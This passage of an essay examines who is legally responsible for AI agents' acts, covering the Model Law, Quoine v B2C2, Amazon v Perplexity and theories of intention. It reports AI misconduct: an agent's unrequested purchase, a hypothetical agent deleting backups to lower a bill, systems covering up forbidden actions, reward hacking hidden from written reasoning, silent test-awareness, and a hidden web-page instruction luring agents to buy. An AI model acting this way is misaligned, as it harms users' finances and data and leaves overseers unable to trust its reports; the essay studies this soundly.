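Article 7 determines which person a system's action is attributed to. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". This is supposed to be the person with the strongest link to the action. A court would identify that person objectively, and could consider who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated, who benefited from the action, the type of contract and the custom of the trade. The person does not have to know about each thing the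 system did.

Article 7 also provides that an action belongs to the user even if its outcome was unexpected. If a faulty program orders forty pairs of shoes, the woman cannot deny that the order was hers merely because she expected one pair. But UNCITRAL separates attribution from its legal consequences, so the order can be hers without her having to pay for it.

Whether she has to pay may depend on article 8, which the drafters made optional because some of them thought existing law was good enough. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if two conditions are met:

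- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The law usually makes people who use automated systems bear the risk of what the systems do. Article 8 is an exception. It covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed yet still produce an unexpected result. The woman could easily meet the first condition, but whether she meets the second depends on the merchant. A shop that mostly sells single pairs to households ought to suspect that an order for forty is a mistake, while a wholesaler would have no reason to.

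This is a better limit than those in Davidson's and Hobbes's accounts, because it protects the woman without requiring the program to understand an instruction. But it protects her only when the merchant could notice the mistake. If the program orders one pair of shoes that she would hate, the limit doesn't help her, because no merchant could tell that the order was a mistake.

### A rule about state of mind

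The drafters considered adding a rule about what a user intends or knows, because much of contract law depends on intent and knowledge. The law may require that a party intended an act or knew its circumstances, and judging whether someone acted in good faith can mean asking what they were thinking. When a program acts without human review, there may be no human thoughts about that act to examine.

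One suggestion was to infer the user's state of mind from how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. The drafters eventually dropped the idea because requirements about intention and knowledge vary so much between legal systems that a single rule might not suit them all. They left judges to decide what is relevant in each case.

A court in Singapore had already had to do this.

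### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran an online cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also traded on it, using a program that kept the exchange supplied with offers to buy and sell. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, so it could no longer receive outside prices and stopped making offers. Most of the offers on the exchange soon disappeared.

Two customers had been trading with borrowed money. The exchange's software calculated that they no longer had enough security for their loans, and automatically began buying ether for them with bitcoin at the best price available. The only offers left came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price when it could not find enough other offers to work from. That price was 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market price was about 0.04. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, about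 250 times what they were worth. No human at any of the companies had approved the trades.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine replied that the buyers had made a mistake and that the contracts should not stand. Under the law of mistake, a court can set aside a contract if one party was mistaken about something fundamental and the other knew it, or in some cases should have known and took advantage. The court therefore had to ask what B2C2 knew, although its program knew nothing and its staff had not been watching.

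In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal thought that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer who wrote B2C2's code, because both programs were deterministic: they did exactly what their code required. The judges considered what the programmer, B2C2 co-founder Maxime Boonen, knew from when he wrote the code until the trades took place. They found that when he set the price of 10 bitcoin, he neither knew nor had reason to know that nobody would ever accept it except by mistake. He had wanted to protect his firm if the market became too thin to price. They also held that the buyers had been mistaken only about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

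Lord Mance, a retired British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. If two people had agreed this price face to face, the seller could not have kept the money, and Mance saw no reason for the result to differ because computers did the dealing.

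The majority looked for something like a virtual intention, an earlier decision that still guides what happens. Mance relied on something more like an interpretative intention, which nobody has formed. Theologians did not accept that kind of intention in a minister, but Mance's use of the idea is easier to defend because he was asking only whether it would be fair to let B2C2 profit from a contract, not whether B2C2 had made one.

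His approach also avoids an odd result of the majority's. Under theirs, a firm risks losing the money if its programmer imagined that a customer might one day pay 250 times too much and left the price in place, but keeps it if the programmer never thought about it. But the majority had a reasonable concern about certainty. Traders rely on completed trades when they make the next ones, and they can more easily know whether a trade will stand if the answer does not depend on how odd the price later looks to a judge.

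The majority's test would be much harder to apply to most AI agents. Nobody writes code that fixes their output with a particular price in mind, so a programmer's thoughts may have little to do with any one purchase. Boonen was also an owner of the firm that used his program, whereas people who use AI agents have usually never met the programmers, who work for somebody else. A court that asked what the programmer knew would be judging the user by a stranger's state of mind.

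### Amazon and Perplexity

The first American appeal about who counts as doing what an AI agent does involved an agent developed by one party and used by another. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent that the court called the Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to find something on a website and buy it. Before Comet came out, Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. When the Assistant began shopping there anyway, Amazon tried to block it and sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop.

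The Assistant was difficult to block because Perplexity had chosen not to identify it. A browser normally sends websites a short text, called a user-agent string, that describes the software being used. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026) reports that Amazon wanted Perplexity to use this string to show when the Assistant was active, so that Amazon could block it.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal law punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, and lets the owner sue if losses reach $5,000 within a year.

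On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon itself had not authorised the access, even though its customers had let the Assistant into their accounts. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold the following week, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

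When the appeal was argued, the judges seemed unsure how to describe what was happening. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August 2026 the three judges unanimously lifted the injunction. Their opinion, by Judge Milan Smith, depends on which computer talks to which. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps:

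1. The browser on the user's own computer asks Amazon for a page and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with what the user asked for.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction about what to do on the page.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again if necessary.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers directly. The court held that the Assistant could not have done so either, because the law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word refers to a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that however advanced the Assistant is, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

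The remaining possibility was that Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers played an active part, because they sent the Assistant instructions for what to do inside customers' accounts. The court answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not the same as gaining access, and that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help.

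Two earlier cases supported different answers. In one, the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the judges assumed the company accessed Facebook's servers and focused on whether it was allowed to. In the other, a browser extension only collected data that Facebook had already sent to its users, and a lower court decided that the extension was not accessing Facebook. The Assistant does more than that extension, but with both tools the company's own servers did not access the website's.

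The judges also worried about users. The same words in the statute define a crime, and courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, its customers might be committing a crime by helping it, and the judges did not believe Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with an AI-assisted browser. They also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, because if the Assistant made shopping worse, users would probably blame the Assistant, which they had chosen to use.

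### What the ruling leaves open

The court wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It decided only what "access" means in two statutes, for one product, on the evidence so far. Because the appeal was about a preliminary injunction, the court found only that Amazon would probably lose on this point. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other law, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service for users.

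The footnote matters to anyone who shops this way because, if the user is the one who enters Amazon's store, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules by sending an AI agent there. In comments printed with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users instead.

On 18 August, Amazon asked a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case (Yona, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, 2026). It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that its ruling should not be allowed to "occupy the field" when there was so little other case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*,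 2026).

The case then went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed a new version of its complaint. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon now alleges that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with data from its own servers. The appeal judges relied heavily on the description of how Comet works, so an important error in it could change the result.

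### Whose tool?

The court's description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person" only partly explains why Perplexity won. It rules out the Assistant as the one who entered Amazon's computers. But Perplexity is a company, and companies count as persons under the statute, so the court still had to decide whose tool the Assistant was. This is harder to decide than with a hammer, which is the tool of whoever swings it, because the user supplies the Assistant's goal and the computer, while Perplexity's servers work out each step.

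The court attributed the access to the user because the user's browser contacted Amazon. This is a sensible way to read a law about entering computers, but a poor general test of whose act something is. If Perplexity moved the browser onto its own servers, the user would still type the same request and get the same shoes. But Perplexity's computers would now contact Amazon directly, and Ropes & Gray warn that a court might then decide that Perplexity was the one gaining access. The purchase would surely still be the user's, so the party that enters a website need not be the party that buys something there.

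WSGR Data Advisor suggests that companies ask who ultimately controls what the tool does. For an AI agent, several parties may share that control. A developer trains the model, which affects how it interprets a vague request. Another company may run it and add standing instructions that the user never sees. The user then gives it a task. If the woman asks for "something decent to run in" and the program picks a particular pair, all three have influenced the choice.

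Goldman compares earlier disputes about who acts online. In one, a company stored television programmes for its customers on its own machines, and a court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In another, Ticketmaster won against a firm whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats, although, as Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran it. He thinks courts may now look closely at how much a software company helps its users, and treat the company as the one acting once it crosses some "currently invisible line".

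For contracts, the law can usually avoid drawing that line. Article 7 of the Model Law attributes an action to the person who used the system for the purpose of that action, and only the woman was trying to buy running shoes. UNCITRAL deliberately wrote the rule to cover people who use systems that somebody else designed and runs, and over which they have little control. The rule also does not change the law of agency, so if the woman is shopping for her employer, the program's order can be attributed to her under article 7 and then to her employer under the ordinary rules about human agents.

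But the answer that suits the merchant may be unfair to the woman using the program. Suppose the company running the program takes a commission from one shoe manufacturer and has instructed the program to favour its shoes. A human agent who did this secretly would be breaking a duty of loyalty to the woman, and she could make him hand over the commission. A program owes no duties and has no money, so any claim she has must be against the company, and she would have to show that the company itself owed her a duty. The Model Law does not cover her relationship with the company.

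This is a good reason not to treat software as a legal agent. An agent takes on obligations, and the rules that let one person bind another are tolerable partly because the principal can enforce those obligations. Letting a program bind people when nobody owes them loyalty would keep the part of agency law that helps merchants without the part that protects principals. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, argue in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents should not become legal persons however much they resemble human agents, and that humans should be responsible for what they do. They are fairly optimistic about preventing unwanted acts, because programs deal with one another through technical interfaces that can restrict what each may do. Such restrictions help most with clear limits, such as a ban on purchases, and would not detect that a program kept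 choosing the shoes that earned its operator the most money.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked Operator, an AI agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs that he could have delivered. He had not asked it to buy any, but it ordered a dozen through the grocery service Instacart with his saved payment card, for $31.43 including delivery and fees. Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before it bought anything, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had failed.

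If Operator had been a human assistant, it would have had no actual authority to buy the eggs, because nobody could reasonably think that a request to look for eggs was an instruction to buy them. The shop would have had to rely on apparent authority. It would have argued that Fowler had let the assistant into his account, where a payment card was saved, and that an order from a customer's own account looks like the customer's order. This argument is fairly strong, though letting someone use an account is not quite the same as telling the shop that they may spend money.

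The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act helps the shop a little, because Fowler cannot object that no human reviewed the order. Section 10 of the Act lets people cancel the effect of some errors they make when dealing with somebody else's automated system, such as typing 11 instead of 1 on a website that gives them no chance to correct it. But Fowler made no error in dealing with Instacart's system. The program on his own side made the error.

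Under the Model Law, his best argument would be that he was not using Operator "for that purpose", since he wanted it to find eggs, not buy them. In ordinary English this seems right. A court might disagree, because the question under article 7 is who has the strongest link to the purchase, and the only other candidate is OpenAI, which neither wanted nor received the eggs. Article 8 would not help him. He could not reasonably have expected the purchase, but Instacart could not have known that, because people often pay too much for groceries.

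The rabbis' rule about misspent Temple money would treat Fowler better. It left the shopkeeper liable for anything outside the householder's errand, and Fowler's errand did not include a purchase. Modern contract law gives more weight to the shop's position because the shop had no way to know what the errand was.

Fowler might also have disputed the charge with his card company. American law limits what a credit-card holder owes for "unauthorized use", but the statute defines this as use by a *person*, other than the cardholder, who has no actual, implied or apparent authority. If Operator is a tool and not a person, arguably no other person used the card. Treating the agent as a tool, which protected Perplexity, could therefore count against a customer whose AI agent had spent money without permission. The statute would have made little difference here, because it lets the card company charge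 the holder up to $50 and the eggs cost less than that.

### Signed mandates

The shop could not tell an order Fowler wanted from one he did not. Designers of payment systems are trying to make that difference visible with signed mandates.

A signed mandate is a digital statement of what a user allows. The user's phone or computer signs it with a secret number, called a private key, producing a signature that matches only that statement. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a program or a thief changes "one pair" to "forty pairs", the signature no longer matches. AP2's two records, one for the user's limits and one for the particular purchase, are signed mandates that a merchant or card issuer can compare.

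A mandate is evidence from the principal, unlike the user-agent string that Amazon wanted. That string only identifies the kind of software visiting a website, and the software can omit or falsify it. Merchants dealing with a human agent have had to infer his authority from things such as his job title or his employer's past conduct. With a mandate, they can read what the principal allowed and check that nobody has altered it.

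Mandates would also make the Model Law's rules work better. If the woman and the merchant both use the protocol, it could serve as the agreed procedure to which article 7 gives priority, and they could agree that an order counts as hers only if it falls within the signed limits. An order for forty pairs would then not be hers, the result that Ludwig's account of status functions suggested. Even without such an agreement, a merchant that had received a mandate for one pair would find it hard to deny, under article 8, that it should have known she did not expect forty. If Fowler's mandate had allowed only searching, the shop would have had a reason to refuse the order for eggs.

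A signed mandate helps less when the request is vague. A request for "something decent to run in, under $100" can be validly signed and still cover thousands of shoes, including ones the woman would never have chosen. The signature also proves only that someone approved the mandate with her key, not that she read it. She may have approved it unread, as Mrs Lloyd did when she signed away her cottages.

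A mandate also does not show that the shop has agreed to deal with an AI agent. Amazon complained that it had not itself given permission. It never claimed that Perplexity's users had not given theirs, and a customer's signature is not evidence of Amazon's permission.

Legislators could build on mandates by presuming that a purchase is authorised whenever the merchant has checked a valid signature and the order is within the limits. The user would then have to prove otherwise. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law provides a precedent. In some circumstances it lets the recipient of an electronic message treat it as the apparent sender's even if an unauthorised person sent it. The new Model Law does not go that far, and its drafters state that article 8 creates no presumption either way.

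Such a presumption would be fair to merchants, who cannot inspect a customer's software. It would be harder on users when the signature is genuine but the program has been misled. For example, someone might hide an instruction in a web page for AI agents to buy an overpriced pair of shoes for $99. If the woman's program follows the instruction and the order is within her limits, she would have to prove what happened inside a system that she did not build and whose records another company probably holds. If the law presumes that the purchase was authorised, it should at least require that company to give her the records.

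## Do AI agents intend anything, and does it matter whose act it is?

During the Amazon appeal, Judge Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. The court did not have to answer, because it held that the Assistant was a tool. The answer matters to anyone who agrees with Garcia-Godinez that a proxy must intend the act it carries out, but *intend* can mean at least three things.

A doer may choose an act because of an outcome, as a cat scratches at a door to get in. A doer may have a plan that guides what it does later. The American philosopher Michael Bratman made plans central to the theory of intention in the 1980s. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Friday stops debating whether to go, looks for a ticket and turns down a dinner invitation for that evening. A doer may also consciously mean something, as people usually do when they apologise.

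A doer can have one of these without the others. The cat probably doesn't plan days ahead. The distracted priest is carrying out a plan while thinking about his dinner instead of the words he is speaking.

### Acting because of an outcome

Computer scientists have defined this sense of intention precisely enough to test machines for it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, starts from the idea that someone intends an outcome if he would not have done the act had it made no difference to that outcome.

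In one example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis would not plant the bomb if it could not affect whether Rufus died, but he would still plant it if it could not affect whether Sibella died. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

The simple test fails if Louis wants them both dead and would plant the bomb to kill either one. If the bomb weren't going to affect Rufus, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so by this test he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by looking at sets of outcomes. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if *both* deaths were going to happen anyway, so he intends both.

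Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adapted this definition to machine learning. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, π is the doer's *policy*, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, π′ is another policy it could have followed, and U is the score, or utility, that it receives. The doer intends the outcomes in a set Y if

E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π′, with Y fixed as π would leave it)

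and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. E stands for the average score the doer expects, given how likely it thinks each possibility is. In other words, if these outcomes were coming anyway, the doer would have done at least as well by doing something else. Halpern's inequality has the same form, but with single acts instead of policies.

Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the doer makes a difference to it. They imagine an app that shows people addictive videos to keep them watching. The app intends its users to watch, but not when a user has fallen asleep with it running, because nothing it showed could have changed whether that user watched.

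### The deleted backups

An AI agent manages a small company's cloud computing. It scores 1 if the monthly bill is under $500 and 0 otherwise. The bill is $600, but the agent can bring it down to $400 by deleting the company's backups and closing the storage plan that holds them. It deletes the backups.

| What was going to happen anyway | Score for deleting | Score for keeping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
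| Nothing | 1 | 0 | Deleting is better |
| A bill under $500 | 1 | 1 | Keeping is just as good, so the agent intended the low bill |
| The loss of the backups | 1 | 0 | Deleting is still better, so the loss was a side effect |

Ward and colleagues give a human parallel. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

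In the last row, whether the agent intended to lose the files depends on how the company pays for storage, which would surprise their owner. If the company pays a fixed price for the plan, losing the files in some other way, such as a disk failure, would leave the bill at $600. If the provider instead charges by the amount stored, losing the files in any way would lower the bill to $400, and an agent that kept the plan open would score 1. The loss would then be the agent's means of lowering the bill, and under the definition a doer intends its means. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee and intends every step it needs to take, including resisting anyone who tries to switch it off.

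Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome can also depend on which alternatives one considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her. Someone has to choose the alternative, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that social expectations may influence the choice.

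The law also has a broader idea of intention. Ward and colleagues note that a person *indirectly* intends a side effect if it is almost certain to follow from what he directly intends, as when someone blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it. Their own definition excludes indirect intention. On the broader view, the agent intended the loss of the backups if it could foresee that loss, whatever the terms of the storage contract.

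### Is the loss the owner's act?

The owner did not want to lose her backups. Under the causal definition, if she pays a fixed price for storage, the agent did not intend to lose them either. But she may still have deleted them through the agent, because an act can belong to a principal who did not intend it, just as Ludwig's investor owns shares he has never heard of.

Suppose the owner told the agent to get the bill under $500 and said it could delete the backups because they were out of date. In a second case, she told it to get the bill under $500 without losing any data. The agent's score depends only on the bill, so it deletes the backups in both cases. Each time, it intends the low bill, and the loss is a side effect. Yet the deletion seems to be hers only in the first case, because she allowed it only then. So whether the agent intended the loss cannot determine whose act it was.

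People often give less helpful instructions than these. The owner might say only "get the bill under $500", without mentioning the backups. If a human assistant then deleted them, American courts would ask whether he could reasonably have believed that she wanted him to. He probably could not, because people keep backups for a reason and losing them can cost far more than $200 a month. A court could ask the same about an AI agent, without deciding whether it has beliefs, by considering how a reasonable assistant would have understood the instruction.

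### Testing real systems

The backups example is easy because we know the agent's score. The AI agents that people use are mostly built on *language models*, programs trained to produce text, and nobody can look up what such a model is trying to achieve, if anything. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition, based on behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome in advance and sees whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two definitions agree for a system that does what is best for its goal in all circumstances and has no other reason to change its behaviour.

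They apply this to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. A program trained on this version reached the coin reliably, but when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it. Only the second program intended to get the coin.

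Ward and colleagues also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept going if the user mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey".

Another test gave a less clear result. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Since its behaviour changed once the outcome was certain, the definition, applied mechanically, implies that GPT-4 had originally intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have shown GPT-4 what the instructions were for, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test works only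 if the observer can fix the outcome without changing anything else, which is hard when any change to the prompt can affect the response.

Newer models have provided stronger evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's AI model Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. It is hard to explain a cover-up without supposing that the system was trying to avoid discovery. But not every failure has an aim. Early in 2026, researchers on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* asked whether failing AI systems would systematically pursue the wrong goals or be a "hot mess" that takes nonsensical actions. A program that orders forty pairs of shoes for the woman who asked for one might be seeking a bulk discount or might have repeated a step by mistake, but she did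 not authorise the order in either case.

The definition may also be too broad. A thermostat turns the heating off if someone warms the room with a fire, so by the behavioural test it had intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it becomes more appropriate to talk of intention the more a system behaves as if it were rationally pursuing a goal. That is reasonable, but if a thermostat can have even a weak version of this kind of intention, then such intention cannot be what distinguishes a proxy from a tool.

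### Having a plan

An AI agent working on a long task often writes a list of steps and consults it. The list can still be a plan even though it is written down, just as a man who follows a shopping list around a supermarket has a plan even if he couldn't recite it. GPT-4 had a very short plan when it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first and moved on to "banana" once that step was done.

In Bratman's sense, though, a plan has to guide later actions. An agent might write a sensible list of steps and then do something else, or arrive at the same steps without using the list. A researcher could check by changing the list halfway through and seeing whether the agent's next steps changed too. A plan also involves commitment, since a person who has decided to go to Boston does not reconsider the trip every hour. Ward and colleagues assume this commitment in their mathematics, because they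 model the doer as choosing its whole policy at once. Real agents can drift, and when an agent takes actions that further no goal, it is not following a plan.

AI agents can also plan without writing their plans down. Lindsey reports that the recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more likely that current systems have plans in Bratman's sense, and harder to tell from their notes what those plans are.

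For simple errands, the whole plan may come from the principal. The woman who wanted running shoes for under $100 decided what to buy and when, so her program only had to watch the price.

### Consciously meaning it

Researchers disagree most about whether AI systems are conscious. Anthropic describes research that found an "emergent mental workspace" in Claude, containing thoughts that do not appear in its output. This finding has attracted interest because, according to one leading theory, a thought is conscious when a workspace in the brain makes it available to many other mental processes. Someone who accepts that theory has some reason to think Claude might consciously mean part of what it writes.

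But the theory is controversial, and the finding concerns how information moves inside the model. Many philosophers think a system could pass information this way without experiencing anything. Anthropic describes related work on emotions carefully, saying that language models "sometimes act like they have emotions". Ward and colleagues cite an earlier warning by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan against applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to language models, and offer their behavioural test partly as a way to use such words without claiming anything about consciousness.

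If a woman decides which shoes she wants before she goes to sleep, an order placed for her while she sleeps takes effect whether or not anyone consciously means it at the time. An apology is different. Laura might feel no regret for pushing her neighbour and ask an AI agent to deal with him, and the agent might send him a moving apology that she never reads. The agent's feelings could not make up for her lack of regret, because even a conscious agent that was truly sorry would be expressing its own regret and not hers.

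### What a model writes about its reasons

Anscombe identified intentional acts by asking people why they did them. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. An experiment that Google ran by accident shows why it is risky to treat that reasoning as a reply to her question.

Developers train a model partly by rewarding good results. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not work. Developers call this *reward hacking* and try to penalise it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reprints the detailed account from *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), a safety report on Google's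 latest model.

Over the run, words connected with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the model was becoming more honest.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often without stopping it from taking them. The run was small, and Google did not use it to make a product, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning is useful evidence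 but not a reliable account.

Billot argued that people could trust a priest's outward conduct because a priest had nothing to gain by withholding his intention. Training had given this model the equivalent of something to gain, because the penalty made silence more successful than candour. The result resembles an external intention without an internal one, although the model need not have secretly resolved to deceive anyone.

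Models also differ in how well they can control the content of their reasoning when asked. Cheng points out that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the test for it did not exist yet.

### Looking inside

Since a model's own account is unreliable, researchers have tried to read its internal activity directly. A language model produces long lists of numbers at each step of its computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe such a list in ordinary language and another copy to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

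Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method on a version of Claude before its release and found cases where it "believed, but did not say" that someone was testing it. A model's written reasoning can leave out facts like this. The method's training doesn't directly reward a description for being true or even readable, so a description could help to rebuild the numbers and still mislead a human reader. For this reason, they checked their main findings with other methods.

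Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies these internal workings, says it has moved away from trying to understand models completely and now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. The tools that turn internal activity into text are among the most promising, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's researchers had already given up on complete understanding, as Smith explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

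Lindsey thinks such tools are becoming more necessary because more of a model's thinking now happens outside its written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

A court cannot yet examine the inside of an AI model and reliably learn why the agent chose a particular pair of shoes. Better tools might one day show that it chose them for their low price, but those tools would not show whether the woman had allowed the agent to spend her money, because that is a fact about her.

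### Letting the instruction govern

Under Catholic doctrine, a minister had only to put his actions at the Church's service. Aquinas thought this necessary because the minister, as an animate instrument, could use his will for something else. An AI agent that picks its own steps could also do something else, whether or not it has a will. Its counterpart to the minister's minimal intention might be that the principal's instruction governs what it does.

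More exactly, an instruction governs an act if the agent does the act because of the instruction and would have acted differently if the principal had changed the instruction in a relevant way. The spinning machine meets this condition because it stops when someone turns it off. The distracted priest also meets it, because he would put down the jug if the parents told him they had changed their minds.

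The agent that deleted the backups fails this test. It deletes them whether the owner says it may or tells it to keep all her data, because the score determines what it does. When she has given permission, its act matches her permission by luck, as with the press officer who announced the merger because of a rumour.

This agent clearly acted because of an outcome, and it may also have had a plan. So being governed by an instruction is different from having intentions in either of those senses. An agent can be governed by an instruction without being conscious or wanting what the principal wants.

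It is also easier to test than a minister's intention. An investigator can often restart the agent from a saved copy, change one sentence of the instruction and see what happens, whereas nobody could repeat a baptism with the same priest in the same state of mind but different instructions from the bishop. The result is better evidence than the agent's stated reasons, but the method has the same weakness as the C-4 test, since changing a sentence may change more than the investigator wanted. The agent may also behave differently because it has recognised that it is being tested, as Claude has sometimes done without mentioning it. An investigator would need many runs, because the same agent can respond differently to the same words.

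### OpenAI's version

OpenAI has adopted a similar idea as a goal for its models. In October 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants them to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the first of these "the foundation of this approach".

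The Spec also contains a *chain of command* for deciding which instructions apply. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model within whatever limits remain. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal independently. It wants them to follow the instructions that apply to them, even when some people would dislike the result. Billot's pagan was in much the same position, since he could baptise a dying man without having any view about what baptism was for.

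OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as follow instructions, so that they can use good judgement when their instructions do not cover a situation. A new part of the Spec describes how a model should use earlier conversations, its memories and other context to work out what a person wants. The rabbis expected something similar of a shaliach (agent) who had to judge how much produce a farmer would have given the priests.

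AP2's designers prefer not to rely on such guesses, at least for payments. The two approaches suit different problems. A merchant cannot check an AI agent's guess about what its user would like, but an agent has to guess to handle a request such as "find me something decent to run in".

Inferring what someone wants can make an agent do less than its instructions literally allow, or more. If the owner says only "get the bill under $500", an agent that understands why people keep backups will leave them alone, or at least ask her first. Inferring extra permission is more dangerous. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had read routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had given them. An agent could reasonably infer limits without asking, but ask before assuming it has permission to do something costly or hard to undo.

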